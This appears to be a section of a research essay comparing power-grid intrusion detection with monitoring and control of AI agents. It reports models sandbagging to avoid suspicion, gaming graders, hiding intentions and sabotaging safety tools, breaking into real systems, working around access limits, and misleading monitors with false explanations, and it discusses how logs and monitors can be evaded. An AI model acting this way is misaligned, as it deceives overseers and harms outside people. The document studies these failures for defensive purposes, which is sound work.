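Some models already reason about their graders openly. In tests designed to reveal this, the two versions of o3 did so in 30 to 32% of cases and took an action aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This is much more direct evidence of concealment than Google's figures, because the model's stated reason was to avoid suspicion. But one published example does not show how often this happens.

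The same ability can undermine the tests. When Højmark and colleagues stated a grader's preference openly, some models treated it as a trap and followed the users or developers instead. One model wrote that it should side with users because the graders would reward that. Its answer looked exactly like that of a model that cared about users. The researchers chose these examples by hand to show that the problem exists, so the examples do not indicate how common it is.

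To hide its intentions from a monitor that reads its reasoning, a model would also have to control what it writes there. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro can do this better than all current models, and that nobody knew at its release because the benchmark that measures this ability did not yet exist. Having the ability does not show that a model uses it to conceal anything, but it does mean that developers cannot assume that clean reasoning reflects everything that influenced an action.

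### Evidence against learned concealment

Tests of some recent models have found no such behaviour. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. This is useful evidence that a model that tries to game its grader will not necessarily attack a monitor. The evidence is weaker if the model recognised the tests, since it might have behaved well for that reason.

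*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four real incidents in which Claude models broke into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described the environment as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models dismissed evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in any of the four incidents. These do not include a separate incident reported by UK government testers.

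These incidents show that a model can do serious harm without trying to hide it, so a monitor that catches only open misconduct is still worth having. They are weaker evidence about whether models conceal misconduct when they have a reason to. A model that believes it is in a simulation has little reason to hide its actions, and Anthropic would have been less likely to find a case in which a model hid them successfully than the four cases it found.

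## Does the lesson of the grid apply to AI agents?

The record of power grids suggests an argument about monitors for AI agents:

1. A monitor that compares behaviour with a model of what is normal accepts some harmful behaviour that fits the model.
2. An agent can learn what the monitor accepts, or training can push it toward such behaviour.
3. The agent controls enough of what the monitor reads to make harmful behaviour fit.
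4. Adjusting the alarm threshold is therefore not enough, and the defence needs some evidence or limit outside the agent's control.

In the linear model of a grid, the first step of the argument is a theorem, and the other steps follow if an intruder knows the grid and controls the right meters. Every step is open to objections when the argument is applied to AI agents.

### Harmful behaviour that looks normal

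For a grid, H determines exactly which alterations leave the residuals unchanged. An AI agent has no equivalent of H, so nobody can calculate which harmful runs a monitor would accept, or how much damage they could do.

A weaker result holds without an equation. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) considers an agent that may send certain emails only with a person's approval. Suppose that in one case the agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In a second case, it also sends a third email without approval and leaves it out of the log. The two logs are identical, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases. "Complied" would be wrong in the second case and "broke the rule" would be wrong in the first, so the only sound verdict is that the log cannot settle the question.

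The reasoning is close to the argument about the grid, where the same readings can come from state x or state x + c. But Zhao's proof covers actions missing from the record, not harmful actions that the monitor observes and scores as normal, which are the more common worry about runtime monitors.

One objection is that much harmful behaviour doesn't look normal. A language model that reads an agent's commands can recognise an attack on a server from what the commands do, even if it has never seen a similar run. Anthropic tested several monitors on the records of three incidents in which Claude models broke into outside computer systems. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and a classifier from its coding product would have blocked two of the incidents. But the models had attacked openly, and Anthropic already knew what had gone wrong when it ran the tests.

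Other harm depends on facts that the monitor may not have. Emailing a contract to a lawyer is routine if the client agreed to it, but otherwise it is a breach of confidence. Some harmful behaviour will therefore fit almost any model of normal work, but the amount has to be measured separately for each monitor and kind of task.

### Whether agents learn what a monitor accepts

A grid intruder who knows H can choose an alteration that fits it and so escapes detection. Developers don't train AI agents to evade monitors, and they can avoid much of the pressure toward evasion seen in Google's training accident by keeping the monitor's alarms out of the training score.

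Training can also make biased reasoning rarer. In its study of the break-ins, Anthropic uses this term for a model interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing its task. Anthropic found examples in reinforcement learning runs, but they did not become more frequent as training went on. Two of its newest models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, had the lowest rates, and adding exercises designed to improve alignment lowered the rate further.

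This is good evidence that reinforcement learning does not spread every fault. It is weaker evidence about avoiding monitors, because a model can reason in a biased way without benefiting from a missed alarm. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a less reassuring result from a November 2025 Anthropic paper. An experimental model trained on real coding exercises began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to do either. The experiment shows that training can produce concealment as a side effect, but not how often this happens in released models.

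Monitors can also influence later models even if those models learn nothing about the monitors. Developers repair the faults they find, so the faults that survive from one version to the next are more likely to be ones their monitors miss. An outsider who plants instructions in a web page can also deliberately adapt to the monitor, however the model was trained. The second step of the argument is therefore true of some agents but not others, depending heavily on how developers use the monitor's results, a choice that a grid operator facing an intruder does not have.

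### Who writes what the monitor reads

A program called the harness passes an agent's tool calls to the tools and writes the record of the run. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks, and in every one the harness was the only writer of that record. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. In the other three, the harness wrote to an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.

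The harness normally belongs to the developer, however, and the model cannot simply rewrite the harness's output. A more basic difference is that falsifying a meter reading changes a number but not the power flow, whereas a tool call is the action itself. An agent that requests a harmless-looking command gets that command. This makes an accurate record of executed commands much harder to falsify than a meter reading, and it is probably the best reason to doubt the comparison with grids.

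But records are not always accurate, even when nobody interferes with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither it nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that replies were missing, for this or one other reason, from the records of 19 of 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, though each record looked complete.

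Some agents may also be able to alter the record. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents use a simple log file that malicious tools or add-ons can overwrite. Anthropic has published test cases in which agents altered records, hid a change to some code or mislabelled a transcript. These cases show that models can do such things, but they don't show how often models do them in ordinary work.

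An agent can mislead a monitor without altering the log. In the most serious of the break-ins, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic later gave the transcript to a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning, the monitor accepted this explanation and missed the incident, though it caught the others. Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 had tried to hide what it did, so a monitor can fail this way even if the model isn't trying to deceive it.

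No physical law ties an agent's words to its actions, so an agent can give a false explanation without changing anything else to support it. In this respect, its task is easier than that of a grid attacker, who usually has to alter several meters. A monitor could ignore the agent's explanation, but OpenAI found that monitors without access to a model's reasoning did far worse.

A possible compromise is for the monitor to judge the outside evidence before reading the explanation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual tool results from the incident, without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to treat the results as signs of a real system. Anthropic did this to understand the incident, not to test a monitor, so it is not known whether reading in this order would improve detection.

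### Whether a better monitor would be enough

On the grid, no threshold can separate false readings that fit the grid model perfectly from unaltered ones. But an AI monitor usually gives harmful runs somewhat higher scores than harmless ones, so a lower threshold will catch more of the harmful runs. The fourth step of the argument therefore needs evidence that improving the monitor eventually stops helping.

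Dai and colleagues tested one version of this. In each of 115 records, they removed, rewrote or invented a single item. Three language models and a panel of people then judged whether each record was genuine. The researchers also tested a ledger, kept outside the harness, that recorded the messages between the harness and the model and the processes the harness ran. Software compared the ledger with the record, identifying items found only in the ledger as missing from the record and items found only in the record as invented.

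| Method of checking | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Comparison with the outside ledger | 97% | 0% |

The last row comes from a different set of records, 66 altered and 84 unaltered, for which the researchers had fixed all the rules in advance. The comparison caught 109 of another 115 altered records in five formats. Gemini behaved like a detector with a low threshold, catching more alterations mainly because it flagged more records of every kind.

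The difference between the ledger and the readers is large enough to support the argument when the question is whether a record is true. It does not show that a second record makes harmful conduct easier to recognise when the first record describes that conduct accurately. The alterations also came from the researchers' script, not from an agent trying to defeat the comparison.

### Replaying, inspecting and retraining a model

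Developers can, at least roughly, rerun a model's misbehavior, inspect its internal workings and train it to behave better, none of which a grid operator can do with an intruder.

Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the environment was real did not meaningfully change the model's actions, although the model acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This casts doubt on its stated reason for continuing. Its activations gave weak evidence that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state. When Anthropic recreated parts of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

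This is a real advantage over the grid, but mostly after the event. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that included a fourth incident. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million. It never found a single root cause for the biased reasoning. Investigators also need a reason to examine a particular run closely, and at this scale they will usually have to rely on an automatic monitor to flag it.

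Copies of a model also share its faults. In the incident with Claude Opus 4.7, four separate runs all attacked the same real company. Random meter faults seldom repeat like this. Repetition multiplies the harm, but it also gives developers several chances to notice a fault that a monitor misses once.

### How the grid's defences compare

Each of the main grid defences has a rough counterpart for AI agents, but the evidence for these counterparts is uneven.

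| Grid defence | Counterpart for AI agents | Evidence from AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Protected measurements | Logs the agent cannot change | Direct tests, but without adaptive adversaries |
| Moving-target defence | Changing monitors, or monitors kept out of training | Mostly inference |
| Watermarks | Planted test cases | Models do recognise tests, but the comparison is inference |
| Bounds on undetected harm | Limits on permissions | Real incidents, but no measured bound |

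### Logs the agent cannot change

Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, built a monitor that uses a protected log. Agents send their reasoning, actions and the data they exchange to this isolated, append-only log, and they cannot read or change earlier entries. Before an action runs, simple rules check it against the log. If a rule applies, a language model examines the action in context. The system can then block the action and shut down the agent. A second language-model process wrote and revised the rules using examples of missed harm and false alarms.

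The researchers tested this on recordings of AI agents doing simulated office work, with 81 harmful runs and 68 harmless ones. None of the tasks had appeared in the tuning data.

| Method | Harmful runs detected | False alarms | Language-model checks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 |
| Check selected actions, before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 |
| Check selected actions, after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 |

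After tuning, the system processed 69% less text than one that checked every action. Tuning almost doubled the detection rate without any new source of evidence, so refining a monitor can be well worth the effort. The false-alarm rates of 5.9% and 11.8% are less certain because they represent only four and eight wrongly flagged runs. On a separate validation set, the tuned system wrongly flagged 24.2% of harmless runs. Even with a false-alarm rate of 5.9%, only about one alarm in nine would be genuine if one run in a hundred were harmful.

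In 14 of the 59 runs the tuned system caught, the only alarm came from the model provider's safety filter, which refused to process the record. Zhang and colleagues count a refusal as an alarm, which is a cautious policy for a system that has to decide whether to stop an agent. If they had ignored refusals, the detection rate would have been at least 55.6%.

These numbers don't measure the value of protecting the log. The study assumes that nobody can tamper with the log, much as the grid proofs set aᵢ = 0 for a protected meter. An append-only store protects entries only after they arrive. The researchers acknowledge that a compromised agent may record misleading reasoning, which the store will preserve unchanged, just as a substation can encrypt a false reading. They leave stronger attackers who know about the monitor to future work.

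The same distinction explains two results about hash chains, in which each log entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) tested a chain on a log of 10,000 events and detected edits and deletions at nine of ten positions. The chain missed only changes to the last entry, which an additional fingerprint for each batch of entries made detectable. But when Dai and colleagues made a harness omit or invent replies as it wrote its record, the chain passed as valid in all 28 runs. A chain can only show that a record has not changed since it was written, so it cannot detect a record that was false from the start.

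A record written by a program the agent has to go through is a closer counterpart to a protected meter. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a design in which a separate program must sign every call that uses a password or similar credential. The program records each call as it signs or refuses it, using a key the agent never holds. An administrator can stop the program, but doing so leaves a detectable gap in the record. File edits and other local actions need no credential, so information about them still comes from the agent's own software, and the log labels it as coming from there.

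Such a log covers only some actions, like an incomplete set of protected meters. For a grid, the basic-set theorem gives the number of meters needed to complete the set. But Zhao proves only that an auditor needs independent evidence to conclude that an agent followed a rule. Whether that evidence is sufficient depends on the system, for instance on whether every email must pass through the gateway that logs it.

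### Changing monitors and keeping them out of training

Developers could adapt moving-target defence by replacing their monitors from time to time, or by keeping one monitor's results out of training so that the model cannot learn from them. The case for both measures rests mostly on inference. The nearest evidence is Google's single comparison run, which hid the model's reasoning from scoring but did not test a monitor held in reserve.

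Changing a monitor leaves the agent's actions and record unchanged, so it may achieve less than changing a line's reactance. Two monitors trained on similar examples may also miss the same things. Replacing a monitor also takes work. In their tests of HARDE, Liu and colleagues found that design guidance developed for one monitor model gave worse results with another.

Secrecy is easier for AI monitors in one way. A grid's new reactances show up in the meter readings, but a monitor that never influences training gives the model nothing to learn from. Developers can easily lose this separation, though, if they use the reserved monitor to choose which version to release or keep retraining until it stops raising alarms. They can probably check it only a limited number of times before the absence of alarms becomes less informative.

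### Planted test cases

A planted test case gives an agent an invented opportunity to misbehave. Like a watermark, it is much less useful if the other side can recognise it.

Models can often tell when they are being tested. Simon Willison quotes a passage from Anthropic's report on Claude Haiku 4.5 about a set of tests with extreme scenarios, including one in which the model could attempt a murder. The model showed many clear signs of recognising all three basic scenarios as tests. Anthropic did not report the full results because it did not trust them to represent the model's behaviour in real situations.

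A model that suspects it is being tested may behave unusually well or, if it believes nothing is real, take risks it would otherwise avoid. In Anthropic's recreation of the PyPI incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so it is difficult to tell how they would behave on the real internet.

The comparison with watermarks is also loose. Genuine readings respond to a watermark automatically, whereas a planted test is separate from the agent's real work, so passing it is weak evidence of how the agent will behave on its next real task unless the model cannot tell the two apart. Anthropic's edits to the Mythos 5 transcript are perhaps a better match. If the model's belief that it was in a simulation had determined its actions, changing the evidence for that belief should have changed the actions. This resemblance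 is an inference, and so far the method has been used to investigate an incident, not to monitor a running agent.

Developers can also plant test cases for the monitor instead of the agent. *Hearsay* did this by altering records after the runs had finished, so no agent could have recognised them. Such cases measure how often a monitor misses known faults, but not how often the agent makes them.

### Limits on what an agent may do

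Urbina and colleagues judged industrial detectors by how much harm an attacker could do without triggering an alarm. For an AI agent, limits on permissions can restrict that harm directly. An agent allowed to pay invoices of up to $100 each could misdirect $5,000 in 50 payments without breaking the rule. A daily cap of $500 would limit each day's loss to that amount, even if the monitor missed every payment. The daily cap works somewhat like a CUSUM test, because it adds small amounts together.

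Several incidents show what happens when the limits are too wide. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes security tests in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The tests also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer enables internet access as standard in such tests. Anthropic believes that none of the four break-ins during its own tests would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Isolation would have worked regardless of what the model believed or how a monitor interpreted its reasoning.

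Narrower restrictions can leave gaps. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. In others, it used outside web services to get around limits in its own tool for fetching pages. The cases found so far had minimal real-world effects. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

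That response replaced a set of detailed restrictions with one broad limit, which is easier to reason about, but tests without the live web are less like the work many agents do. Deployed agents often need the internet, so their developers have to rely on finer controls. For example, according to the documentation for Anthropic's *web fetch tool*, Claude can open only addresses that the user supplied or that earlier searches and fetches returned. This reduces the risk that an agent will send private data out in an address it composed itself. The October cases are a reason to test such rules as carefully as the monitor.

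Monitors and limits can work together. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment or unexpected internet access. If the classifier flags an action, it prevents the action from running, ends the task and alerts a person. This protects only against actions the classifier detects, so it cannot replace a limit that applies to every action.

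No one appears to have published measurements like Urbina and colleagues' for AI. These would be easiest to make for harm that people can count, such as money spent or files deleted. Leaked information is harder to bound because a single message may disclose a password or a medical record, so a cap on the number of messages would not help.
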